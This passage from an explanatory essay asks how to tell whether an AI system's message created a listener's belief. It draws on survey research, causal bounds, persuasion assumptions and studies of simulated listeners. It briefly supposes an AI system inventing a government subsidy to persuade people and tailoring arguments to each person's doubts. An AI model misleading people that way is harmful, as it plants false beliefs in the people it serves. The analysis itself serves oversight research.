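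Say she answers 80% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. These answers average to the known 50% only if recovery has a weight of 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50. This determines her probability for every combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralyzed |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Gets the placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Her probability that he recovers if he gets the placebo is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10, which is also what she would have believed had nobody mentioned a trial. Her current probability is 0.25, because she thinks the drug might help him. So the method infers a counterfactual belief from answers she gives in a different situation.

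The method works only if the conditions hold, and researchers can't verify the first three from her choices, although her choices can sometimes disprove them. Suppose she privately thinks the doctors will favor her husband, giving him a 60% chance of getting the drug. The same two answers then imply that her belief without the trial would have been 0.25, but researchers who assume a 50% chance would still compute 0.10. Tsakas compares proxies to instrumental variables in statistics, which also replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend.

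A proxy for the homeowner could follow another of his examples, in which a doctor who predicts recovery may be an expert or a charlatan. Researchers could tell her that lower bills with a heat pump were predicted by someone who is equally likely to be a qualified surveyor or a fraud who guesses at random. They would ask how likely it is that the person was a surveyor if the bills fall, and how likely it is if they don't. This would work less well if she had paid for the prediction, because she would care whether she had hired a fraud.

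### Answers that people don't mean

The evaluator could ask the homeowner how confident she is, but people don't always say what they think. In a study published in 2018, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's visibly smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. Most of that difference probably came from people showing support for Trump rather than misjudging the photographs.

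In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered people small payments for answering factual questions correctly or admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, and people often recognized their own ignorance. Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. According to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, the political scientist Matthew Graham reanalyzed 44 studies of payments and other ways to discourage partisan answers, and found that these reduced the measured bias by about 25% on average.

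Researchers disagree about why paying people changes their answers. As Graham explains in PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, people may be "outright lying", or biased reasoning may distort how they turn what they have noticed into an answer. The evaluator needs to know which explanation applies. If the homeowner is lying to support her party's line on heat pumps, her paid answer is closer to her belief. But if payment makes her think harder than she normally would, her unpaid answer may better reflect what she believes when a salesman calls.

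Paying for accuracy also brings back the problem with bets. Under a quadratic scoring rule, a payment formula intended to reward honesty, someone who reports a probability r receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If she cares only about her expected payment, her best report is her true belief p. But if a dollar is worth k times as much to her when the event happens, her best report is

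r = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.50 and k = 2, the homeowner should report 0.67, the same wrong figure inferred from her bets. Smaller payments don't help, because k stays the same. Asking her without payment avoids this distortion but gives her no financial reason to be honest.

### Answers made up on the spot

Even a sincere answer may not report a belief that existed before the question. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse examined surveys that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random.

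Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, instead assumed that most people have conflicting views on most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind most easily. The homeowner may say 0.40 just after talking to the neighbor whose heat pump broke down, and 0.70 just after being in her well-insulated attic. On their account, a message could raise her answer by reminding her of the insulation, without telling her anything new.

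People who say they are certain may not have a settled belief either. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2023) asked people the same factual questions twice. People who were 100% certain of an answer the first time gave it an average probability of about 0.95 the second time if it was correct, but only about 0.75 if it was wrong. He interprets most of these confident errors as "miseducated" guesses, inferred from related things people know. An evaluator that relied on a single answer would therefore tend to overestimate how firmly a misled listener holds a false belief.

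If people make up their answers, there may be no definite belief for the evaluator to recover. One reply is that a belief need not be a stored answer. Frank Ramsey, in the essay *Truth and Probability*, treated a degree of belief as roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. A person can have such a disposition before anyone tests it, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Survey researchers take a similar approach. In Graham's model, the belief that person i reports at time t is

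p_i + ε_it

where p_i is a probability, the person's true belief, and ε_it is an error that changes from one occasion to the next. The true belief exists by definition, and low retest agreement shows only that the errors are large.

Averaging a person's answers gives the evaluator something to estimate, but it leaves out differences that matter for decisions. A homeowner who always answers 0.50 has the same average as one who answers 0.20 half the time and 0.80 the other half. If each signs an installation contract whenever her confidence reaches 0.70, the first never signs, while the second signs half the contracts she is offered. The average also depends on which occasions count, since a homeowner may answer differently alone at home and in a showroom. Ramsey's disposition doesn't solve the problem with bets, because what the homeowner is prepared to do depends on what she wants as well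 as what she believes.

### Assumptions about how people choose

To get from behavior to belief, the evaluator needs a rule for how a person with a given belief behaves. AI researchers often assume Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the options are close. The probability that someone accepts an offer is then

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

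where d is her expected gain and β measures how consistently she picks the better option. Suppose a ticket costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if a heat pump would cut the homeowner's bills, and she buys it 73% of the time. If β is 10 per dollar, her expected gain is 10 cents and her belief is 0.60. If β is 4, her expected gain is 25 cents and her belief is 0.75. A wrong guess about her consistency would therefore change the estimate by 0.15.

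The evaluator can avoid guessing β by varying the price. Under this rule, she buys the ticket half the time when its price in dollars equals her belief, whatever β is. But if she also dislikes gambling and needs an expected gain of 10 cents to be indifferent about buying, the evaluator would underestimate her belief by 0.10. More observations of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

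*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies the reverse problem, in which a system knows what a person believes and has to infer what she values. Lang and Forré mention an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A system that knew about this mistake could work out that they valued grasping.

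In their model, a person believes that the thing she is judging, o, has each feature ω to some degree ε_ω(o), and she assigns the feature a value R_ω. Her feedback is

Σ ε_ω(o) × R_ω

Like the bets, the feedback depends only on products of beliefs and values, so it stays the same if we double every ε and halve every R. Lang and Forré also point out that a trivial model with a single feature, "goodness", always fits the feedback, so a good fit doesn't show that the evaluator has found the person's beliefs.

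If the system does know the person's beliefs, it can infer their values as long as their beliefs about the examples vary enough. In one example, a person rates four pieces of computer code. One contains a security vulnerability, but she misses it and doesn't think any of the others has one. Her ratings therefore don't show how much she dislikes vulnerabilities, and a system that learns from them could reward vulnerable code. Adding a piece of code in which she does spot a vulnerability solves the problem, provided the system knows that she missed the earlier one.

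Making a wrong assumption about her beliefs is worse than leaving them unknown. If the system assumes that she noticed the vulnerability in the original four pieces, the equations have exactly one solution, in which she doesn't mind vulnerabilities at all. The assumption turns an open question into a wrong answer, and the system can't detect the mistake from her ratings.

The evaluator has to work in the other direction, from values to beliefs, and even complete knowledge of the homeowner's values may not be enough. Suppose she values lower bills at 2 and a quiet house at 1, and rates a heat pump at 2. She may be sure that the pump will lower her bills and be noisy (1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2), or she may see a 50% chance of lower bills and be sure that the pump will be quiet (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2).

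Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model of those beliefs is enough to infer the person's values if it can represent everything the true model can and still allows only one answer about those values. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model. To give it human blind spots, developers could instruct the AI to think like a typical person or use an earlier, less capable version of the AI. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. Digital twins that know more than the people they simulate show why it is difficult.

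### More questions and brain data

A superhuman predictor could try to separate the homeowner's beliefs from her wants by asking more questions. It might ask how much she likes to gamble, and what she would do with an extra $1,000 if heat pumps turned out to work. Her answers could rule out many combinations of beliefs and wants that fit her bets.

But asking can change the belief. A question about running costs in January may make her think about January for the first time. In Tsakas's example, news of the drug trial raised the wife's belief from 0.10 to 0.25, and the researchers could work back to 0.10 only because they knew how the news had affected her. The measuring procedure also affects the result. After Graham gave people a 60-to-90-second exercise in judging how certain a fictional person was, their wrong answers became about 40% more stable over time, probably because they had learned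 to use the certainty scale better.

Researchers can estimate the average effect of asking by questioning a random half of a group and comparing how the two halves behave later. The predictor could also question a digital twin of the homeowner, which would leave her undisturbed. However, the twin's answers would reflect what its model already assumes about how her beliefs and wants produce her behavior.

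Brain data can have the same problem, even though they don't depend on what the homeowner chooses to say. To read probabilities from brain scans, someone has to train a decoder on cases in which the person's belief is already known. If those beliefs are inferred from the bets of people like her, the decoder will learn to output 0.67 for someone who believes 0.50.

A better approach would be to train the decoder on questions where people have no stake and no reason to lie, such as dice rolls with known odds, and then use it on beliefs about heat pumps. This assumes that the brain represents both kinds of belief the same way. Like Tsakas's conditions, that assumption might be reasonable, but the homeowner's behavior couldn't confirm it.

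Lang and Forré cite related evidence from AI models. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, even when the model outputs something false. Another team trained a model to predict how people behave in experiments, and its internal representations could also be used to predict people's brain activity during the same tasks. These results make it more plausible that a decoder could detect information that people don't report. But predicting brain activity is different from reading a degree of belief from it, and a scan taken after the homeowner receives the message can't record what the homeowner would have believed without it.

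## What can be known about one listener's unobserved belief

Suppose that the evaluator can read anyone's belief perfectly and, for simplicity, that the homeowner either believes a heat pump would cut her bills or doesn't. Suppose also that researchers have run a randomized experiment on an unlimited number of people like her. The evaluator then knows exactly what share of them believe this after receiving the message and what share believe it without the message. It still doesn't know whether she would have believed it without the message, because the researchers could observe each person under only one of the two conditions.

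Testing the same person under both conditions doesn't solve this. If researchers observe her before sending the message, they learn only her starting belief, and once she has heard it, they can no longer observe what she would believe without it.

### From two percentages to a range

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example from website testing. Half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and so do half of those shown the new version. The test results would be the same whether the change affected nobody or won over everyone who would not have clicked and put off everyone who would have.

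In the homeowner's case, say that 70% of listeners believe after the message and 40% believe without it. Each listener is one of four kinds, and the last two columns show two very different populations that fit these percentages:

| Kind of listener | Believes with the message | Believes without it | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message creates the belief | Yes | No | 30% | 60% |
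| Believes either way | Yes | Yes | 40% | 10% |
| The message backfires | No | Yes | 0% | 30% |
| Believes neither way | No | No | 30% | 0% |

These two populations are the extremes. Write p1 for the chance of belief with the message, p0 for the chance without it, c for the share whose belief the message creates, and b for the share on whom it backfires. People who believe either way count toward both p1 and p0, so they drop out when we subtract, which leaves c − b = p1 − p0. Since b can't be negative, c is at least p1 − p0, or 30%. It also can't exceed the share who believe with the message (70%) or the share who don't believe without it (60%). In general,

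max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ c ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived these bounds and showed that nobody can tighten them without further data or assumptions.

The evaluator also knows that the homeowner received the message and believes, which places her among the 70% of listeners who believe after receiving it. Between 30% and 60% of all listeners believe because of the message. Dividing those figures by 0.70 gives a chance of between 43% and 86% that she would otherwise not have believed, which Tian and Pearl call the probability of necessity. Because that range includes 50%, the evaluator can't say whether the message more likely than not made the difference, even with an unlimited experiment and perfect measurement.

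### Why better prediction helps

The width of the range for c is the upper bound minus the lower one. When p1 is at least p0, this is min(p1, 1 − p0) − (p1 − p0), which simplifies to min(p0, 1 − p1). When p1 is smaller, it is min(p1, 1 − p0). Both cases fit one formula:

width = min(p0, p1, 1 − p0, 1 − p1)

For 70% and 40%, the smallest of the four numbers is 0.30. The range shrinks to a single value as the outcome in either condition becomes certain. For example, if nobody would believe without the message, then everyone who believes after it does so because of it. Kallus proves the corresponding result for the share of people whom a change harms. We can determine that share from data only if, among people with the same known characteristics, the outcome is certain in at least one of the two conditions.

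This is the best argument that a superhuman predictor would help. It could use what it knows about each listener to sort people into groups whose responses are nearly certain. Suppose it finds that the population consists of two equal halves:

| | Believes with the message | Believes without it | Message creates the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 95% | 5% | 90% to 95% |
| Second half | 45% | 75% | 0% to 25% |
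| Everyone | 70% | 40% | 45% to 60% |

The range for the whole population has shrunk from 30 points to 15, but the gain for individuals can be larger. If the homeowner is in the first half and believes after the message, the chance that she would otherwise not have believed is at least 95%. For a believer in the second half, that chance is at most 56%.

Some influence is easy to attribute even without a superhuman predictor. Suppose the AI system invents a government subsidy. Hardly anyone would believe in that subsidy without being told about it, so p0 might be 1%. If half the listeners believe the claim afterward, at least 98% of those believers owe their belief to the message. A slanted reply on a widely discussed topic is much harder to judge, because many people would have reached the same belief some other way.

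The argument holds only if both chances are causally correct, meaning that they describe what would happen to this kind of listener if someone sent the message and if someone withheld it. A simulator that predicts people's answers correctly can still fail this condition if it gets the effects of messages wrong. Suppose it gives 95% and 5% for listeners like the homeowner when the true figures are 95% and 60%. The true chance that she would otherwise not have believed is then between 37% and 42%, but the evaluator computes at least 95%. The computed range is narrow whether or not the simulator's figures are correct, so a narrow range doesn't indicate that the result is right.

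For statements about groups, randomized data offer some protection against errors in the predictive model. Ji, Lei and Spector (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects*, developed a method whose bounds stay valid in large experiments even if the model is badly wrong. With yes-or-no beliefs, the share of created beliefs in any group is at least zero and at least the measured difference between the two conditions. Researchers use the model only to choose one of these two lower bounds for each group, and they then compute the bound from outcomes that played no part in the choice. In the example, the right choices are the difference for the first half (90%) and zero for the second, which average to 45%. A bad model might lead researchers to choose the difference for both halves, which gives 30%, a weaker but still valid lower bound. The method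 narrowed the estimated ranges in all three applications that Ji and colleagues tried.

This protection doesn't extend to the homeowner. If she is singled out by a combination of facts that nobody else shares, there is no matching group in which to check the predictor's 95% and 5% for her.

### Her choice to ask

The fact that she asked the question is also evidence. Suppose half of all homeowners ask the AI system about heat pumps. In an experiment that withholds the answer from everyone, 40 of every 100 homeowners believe. Ordinary records show that 70% of those who never ask believe, which accounts for 35 of the 40. Only 5 of the 50 askers, or 10%, would therefore believe without an answer. If 70% of askers believe after getting one, the chance that a believing asker would otherwise not have believed is at least (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 86%. Using the experiment alone, the lower bound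 would be 43%.

Tian and Pearl illustrate the method with an invented lawsuit over a drug, using numbers they admit are contrived. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the drug seems to cause few deaths. But among people who choose for themselves, only 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Combining the figures shows that everyone who chose the drug and died would have survived without it, because the people who would have died anyway had all avoided it. Real data will rarely be so conclusive, but a chatbot developer could easily collect the most useful figure by withholding answers from a random sample of people who ask.

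### Following her reasoning step by step

A superhuman predictor might also watch the message take effect. It could check that the homeowner read the paragraph on insulation, understood it, and lowered her estimate of the running costs. Enough of these observations would seem to show that the message changed her mind.

In *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022) found that observing the steps between a cause and an effect adds surprisingly little to what can be known about whether one produced the other in a particular case. In their example, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy, and the probability that the medicine made her healthy is between 50% and 100%. If the medicine works through a chain of similar steps, and researchers know how often each step leads to the next and observe that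 every step occurred in Ann's case, the minimum probability rises from 50% to no more than 58%, however many steps there are.

However, each successful step might have happened anyway. Dividing the process into more steps makes each link more convincing but adds more links that could fail. With five equal steps, the floor for each link in Ann's case is about 89%, and multiplying the five floors together gives only about 56%.

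For the homeowner, the same formula raises the lower bound from 43% to about 50%. Even the most favorable chain of steps can't raise it above 1 − p0, or 60%. If more than half of listeners would believe without the message, observing the steps can't guarantee that the message was more likely than not to have made the difference. Observing them is more useful for showing that a speaker wasn't responsible. If the message could only have worked through the paragraph on insulation, and the homeowner never read it, the message didn't create her belief.

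Facts about the listener from before the message have no such limit. Dawid and colleagues show that the right one can in principle settle the case completely. An evaluator that wants to attribute a belief should therefore put more effort into learning what the listener was like before the message than into watching her read it.

### Assumptions that give a single answer

The evaluator can also replace the range with a single number by assuming how the two beliefs are related. The most common assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the message never backfires. Under this assumption, b is zero, c is 30%, and the chance that the homeowner would otherwise not have believed is 43%.

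Economists often assume monotonicity when they measure persuasion. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, study the persuasion rate, which leaves out people who would have agreed anyway so that the speaker gets no credit for them. Under monotonicity, this rate is the average effect divided by the share who would not otherwise have believed, or 0.30 / 0.60 = 50% in the homeowner's case. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) calls the assumption "a plausible condition in the context of persuasive messages".

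Monotonicity can fail for individuals even when no backfire appears on average. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) discusses a school curriculum designed to bring students' views closer to the government's. Researchers had found no significant movement the other way on average, but some students may have reacted against a curriculum they saw as coercive. A homeowner who suspects that a chatbot is selling something could react similarly. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired on average. That makes large backfire effects less likely, but monotonicity requires that nobody move the other way.

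Whether the assumption is plausible also depends on what researchers measure. In *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, Jun and Lee (2025) reanalyze data on 56 televised election debates. They measure whether the vote a person intends when surveyed matches the vote they later cast. Assuming that a debate before the survey never turns a match into a mismatch, they conclude that the persuasion rate was at most about 3%. They point out that the assumption would fail in a study of a biased debate in Brazil in 1989, which could have led voters to abandon a candidate they had already chosen.

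A small amount of backfiring can change the verdict. Because c = 0.30 + b, each percentage point of backfiring adds a percentage point of created belief. If the message backfires on 5% of listeners, it creates belief in 35%, and the chance that the homeowner would otherwise not have believed reaches 50%. Assuming that messages never backfire therefore always gives the answer most favorable to the speaker. Data can sometimes refute this assumption. In the earlier example, the message lowered belief from 75% to 45% in the second half of the population, so it must have backfired on at least 30% of that half.

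A milder assumption is that people who would believe without the message are at least as likely as others to believe with it. This rules out populations like B, in which the message mostly swaps believers and disbelievers. At least 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% of listeners must then believe either way, so the message creates belief in at most 42%. The chance that the homeowner would not have believed without the message is then between 43% and 60%. Wu and Wang report that assuming a positive link of this kind is often reasonable, but warn that researchers can't confirm such assumptions from the data.

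When belief is a matter of degree, knowing that the message never lowers anyone's confidence (monotonicity) usually doesn't tell the evaluator how far it raised the homeowner's. In *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) assume instead that people would rank the same with or without the message. Under this assumption, if the homeowner's 0.80 is higher than 70% of the beliefs among similar people who received the message, then without it she would have held the belief that is higher than 70% of those among similar people who didn't receive it.

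Messages can break this assumption without backfiring on anyone. Take just two people, the homeowner and a friend:

| | True belief without the message | Belief with the message | True shift | Shift if ranks stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Friend | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.40 |

The message raised both beliefs, but it raised the skeptic's more, so she ended up more convinced than her friend. Assuming rank preservation therefore gives the correct average shift but the wrong shift for each person. An AI system that tailors its arguments to each person's doubts could easily have this effect, so the assumption is least safe in the cases where regulators most need to know how a message affected an individual.

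*Deep Counterfactual Estimation with Categorical Background Variables* (De Brouwer, 2022) assumes that people's hidden differences come mainly from a few distinct types, such as the stages of a disease. If each type responds differently enough, the evaluator can identify someone's type from their response and predict how that type would respond to something else. But the proof relies on treatments that vary continuously, as a dose does, so that researchers can follow each type from one treatment to another. There is no obvious series of small steps between a detailed reply and silence.

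Mueller (2021), in a thesis supervised by Pearl, wrote that the ranges are often too wide to be informative and that the assumptions needed to reduce them to a single number are often too strong to defend.

### If belief formation is chancy or chaotic

The discussion so far has assumed that each listener would have had a definite belief if the speaker had said nothing, even though nobody could observe it. Wu and Wang note that computing an individual's counterfactual outcome requires treating that outcome as fixed. But it may not be fixed. Even a complete description of the homeowner and her surroundings might leave a 40% chance that she would come to hold the belief.

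Chaos poses a different problem, because a chaotic system has a definite outcome, but tiny differences at the start grow until they determine it. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made this famous in the 1960s as a limit on weather forecasting. Suppose that the evaluator's error about the homeowner's circumstances starts at 0.1% of the possible range and doubles every day. After nine days it exceeds 50%, and the forecast is nearly useless. Measuring everything 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days. Under these assumptions, a superhuman predictor would do much better over an evening than over a month.

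Nobody has shown that individual beliefs behave like this, but there is good evidence that social influence can make outcomes hard to predict. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. The researchers put some of them in eight separate groups, where people could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise a song could be a hit in one group and fail in another. If the homeowner's view under silence would depend on what her friends came to think, it may be unpredictable for the same reason.

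Poor predictions alone don't prove that outcomes depend on chance. In a 2020 study that Salganik also led, 160 teams used thousands of facts about families to predict outcomes such as children's school grades. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Chance might explain the errors, but so might facts that nobody had recorded or methods that have since improved.

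Some apparently random events also leave records. The evaluator can look up whether the neighbor whose heat pump broke down was in his front garden on Tuesday, and can hold that fixed because the message to the homeowner probably didn't affect it. But it can't look up whether the homeowner would have gone outside at that moment if she hadn't been reading the reply.

One part of the calculation would be easier if a listener's belief depended partly on pure chance. The range of 43% to 86% arises because the evaluator doesn't know how a listener's belief with the message is linked to her belief without it. Suppose that, given every fact about the homeowner, she has a 70% chance of believing with the message and a 40% chance without it, and that the two outcomes are independent. Her actual belief then gives no further evidence about what she would have believed without the message, and the chance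 that she would not have believed is 1 − 0.40 = 60%.

But the evaluator can't learn from the experiment whether it is in this situation. Forty percent of people will believe under silence whether each of them has a 40% chance of believing or 40% of them are certain to believe and the rest are certain not to. In their calculations for decisions about the future, Tian and Pearl assume that a person's hidden characteristics stay the same in the meantime. They consider this assumption reasonable for a patient's susceptibility to a drug, less reasonable for people under a stream of changing influences, and wrong for quantum events. A homeowner forming an opinion over a week is closer to the second case than to the first.

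### Whether a probability is enough for a verdict

If chance is real, the claim that the listener would not otherwise have held her belief may have no simple truth value. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that such claims are false when the outcome would have been a matter of chance, just as it is false that an untossed coin would have landed heads. A rule that requires a definite counterfactual belief would then have nothing to apply to, though a rule about probabilities could still work if it specified which probability to use.

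Civil courts already use such a rule when they ask whether something is more likely than not. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. This is a cautious test, because if p1 is more than twice p0, the chance that the harm would not otherwise have happened must exceed 50%. Applying the 50% standard to the examples above gives:

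| Chance of belief with and without the message | Chance that a believer would otherwise not have believed | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 43% to 86% | Can't tell |
| 95% and 5% | 95% to 100% | Yes |
| 95% and 60% | 37% to 42% | No |
| 45% and 75% | 0% to 56% | Can't tell |

When belief is a matter of degree, the same probability distribution can lead to different verdicts under different rules. In the earlier example of a week of silence, the expected shift was about 0.32, but there was a 20% chance that the homeowner would have talked to her neighbor, in which case the shift was 0.60. A rule that flags messages with an expected shift above 0.40 would not flag this one, but a rule that flags messages with at least a 10% chance of a shift above 0.40 would. The evaluator can apply either rule without knowing whether she would have talked to the neighbor.

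Many people are reluctant to judge an individual case on statistics alone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any given spectator is more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet it seems wrong to make one of them pay damages on that basis. The objection has less force against an AI system that sent its message to everyone. Holding every spectator liable would punish 499 people for what the others did, whereas a single speaker is responsible for the message's effect on all its listeners.

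If 70% of listeners believe the claim after hearing the message and 40% would have believed it anyway, a regulator can conclude that the message created the belief in at least 300 of every 1,000 listeners, and perhaps in as many as 600. The regulator can use that range to set a fine based on the number of people affected, even though nobody can identify them, but the range isn't enough to decide whether the homeowner should get her money back.

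## When equally good listener models disagree

The regulator's calculation assumed that 70% of listeners believe the claim with the message and 40% without it. An evaluator usually has to get such figures from a listener model, and developers can often build several models that fit the available data equally well but make different predictions where there are no data. This problem is in addition to the ranges just described, which remain even with a single correct model.

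Suppose two models fit a company's chat records equally well, and both correctly predict that the homeowner is 80% confident after the reply. Model A estimates that she would have been 50% confident with no reply, while Model B estimates 75%, so the belief shift is 30 percentage points under A and 5 under B. A rule that flags shifts above 20 points would flag the reply only if the evaluator used Model A.

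### Equal fit, different answers

The models can disagree because the records contain only people who got a reply. In Model A, people who ask about heat pumps start out undecided, and the reply accounts for the rest of their confidence. In Model B, they are nearly convinced before they ask. The records determine their confidence after the reply, 0.80, but not how much of it came from the reply, and a million more records of the same kind would not reduce the disagreement.

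D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on new data from the same source. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts reveal the growth rate but neither β nor D. Suppose the rate is 0.1 per day. People might be infectious for 2 days with β at 0.6, or for 20 days with β at 0.15. In the standard epidemic model, the share of the population infected at the same time then peaks at about 1.5% in the one case and 30% in the other. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated data, its forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting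 program happened to start.

They found the same problem in real data when they built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure, partly from people's genes. The models were about equally accurate for British people, but their accuracy varied much more in a non-British group. The correlation between the models' ranks in the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best model for British people would have helped very little in finding an accurate one for the non-British group.

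Hullman and colleagues describe a common practice called "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers check a simulator against human data in one setting and then use it in another where they have none. Some researchers propose using this practice for counterfactuals that nobody can observe. If the simulator is underspecified, passing the check doesn't show that it will be right in the new setting, because another simulator that passed the same check may give a different answer there.

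Outside information, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious, can resolve a disagreement between epidemic models. For the homeowner, it could come from withholding replies from 25 randomly chosen people who ask. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20, the average belief of these 25 people has a standard error of 0.04. The models' predictions are 0.25 apart, so even this small trial would probably rule out at least one of them as a description of the group.

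It wouldn't settle what the homeowner herself would have believed. Two models can agree that similar people average 0.60 under silence and still put her at 0.50 and 0.75. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have numerous equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions for individuals. If two models each have a typical error of e, and their errors average zero and have a correlation of r, the typical difference between their predictions is

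e√(2(1 − r))

The best twins in the German household survey would leave a typical error of about 0.16. If their errors were unrelated, two models that accurate would typically differ by 0.23, which is more than the 0.20 the rule allows.

### Three simulated listeners

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found a disagreement of this kind among simulators of persuasion. In their framework, PersuasionTrace, people rate a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid", discuss it with GPT-5, and rate it again after each of its messages. The researchers compared three simulated listeners:

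- *Plain.* A language model plays the listener.
- *Belief map.* The same kind of model also gets a description of how beliefs relevant to the claim are connected.
- *Bayesian network.* The simulator stores those beliefs as linked probabilities. A language model splits each message into separate arguments, a fixed rule updates the probabilities, and the language model writes the listener's reply.

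To measure accuracy, the researchers started each simulator with a real person's beliefs, ran the conversation, and compared the result with that of another person who had started with similar beliefs. They called the average difference the replay error. They then had six persuaders argue with each simulator about 27 claims. Five persuaders were recent language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The sixth, a "naive" persuader, only repeated that the claim was true or false.

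| Simulated listener | Replay error | Rank of the naive persuader, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1454 | 2nd |
| Belief map | 0.1450 | 1st |
| Bayesian network | 0.1429 | 6th |

Replay error would have given an evaluator almost no reason to choose one simulator over another. Yet the evaluator would have found the naive persuader to be the most influential of the six with the belief map and the least influential with the Bayesian network. In one conversation, the plain simulator started with a belief of 0.03 that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5's arguments against censorship left that belief unchanged, while the naive persuader, also arguing against censorship, moved it to 0.92.

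The human samples were small. The replay test used 76 people and one claim, and the whole study analyzed 255 conversations. Moore and colleagues call the differences in replay error a "pilot signal". A language model that judged the transcripts rated the Bayesian network about as human-like as real people, and the other two models well below that. It also seems unlikely that repetition alone would persuade people better than GPT-5.4 does. But the human participants talked to GPT-5, not to the naive persuader, so the study can't confirm which ranking is right.

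Research on simulated customers and assistants gives mixed evidence about how often such disagreement matters. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that replacing only the model playing the customer changed an AI agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered simulators in ways that favored selected agents, and found that those agents' scores and ranks could change substantially while the results of available checks on the simulators barely changed. By contrast, in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an agent's scores had a standard deviation of only about 2 points across different simulated users. *HAS-Bench* (2026) found that agents did better with help from a simulated user than alone, whichever model played the user.

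The type of task may explain some of this. If a simulated user only has to supply a fact that the agent needs, most competent models will supply the same fact. A persuasion test measures how much the simulated user's belief changes, so any difference in how easily the simulators are persuaded directly affects the score.

### Choices made by the analyst

Even with a single simulator, someone has to decide how to run it. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people's answers to two questionnaires, one on feelings toward Black and white Americans and one on whether people get what they deserve. Cummins varied the language model, the setting that controls how random or thorough it is, the personal details in the prompt, and how many questions the model answered at once. This produced 252 combinations, most of them defensible.

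The two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate combination gave 0.24, but raising the same model's randomness changed this to −0.18. Cummins also used 66 combinations to rerun a well-known study of simulated voters. The match between simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original study.

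*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated clients comparing two revisions of a contract favored different ones under two different prompts. With personal profiles, the clients accepted one revision more often by 17 percentage points, and without profiles they accepted the other more often by almost as much. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the missing profiles may not be the only cause.

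If we test many combinations and keep the most accurate, that combination may be much less accurate for other people. When Cummins chose the best combination using half of the 85 people, it missed the human correlation by 0.003 for that half and by 0.381 for the other. The sample was so small that the human correlation also differed between the halves, at 0.165 and 0.357. In the study of voters, which used 500 people, the best combination was much more consistent, with a match of 0.88 in one half and 0.80 in the other. However, accuracy on one measure was a poor guide to accuracy on another.

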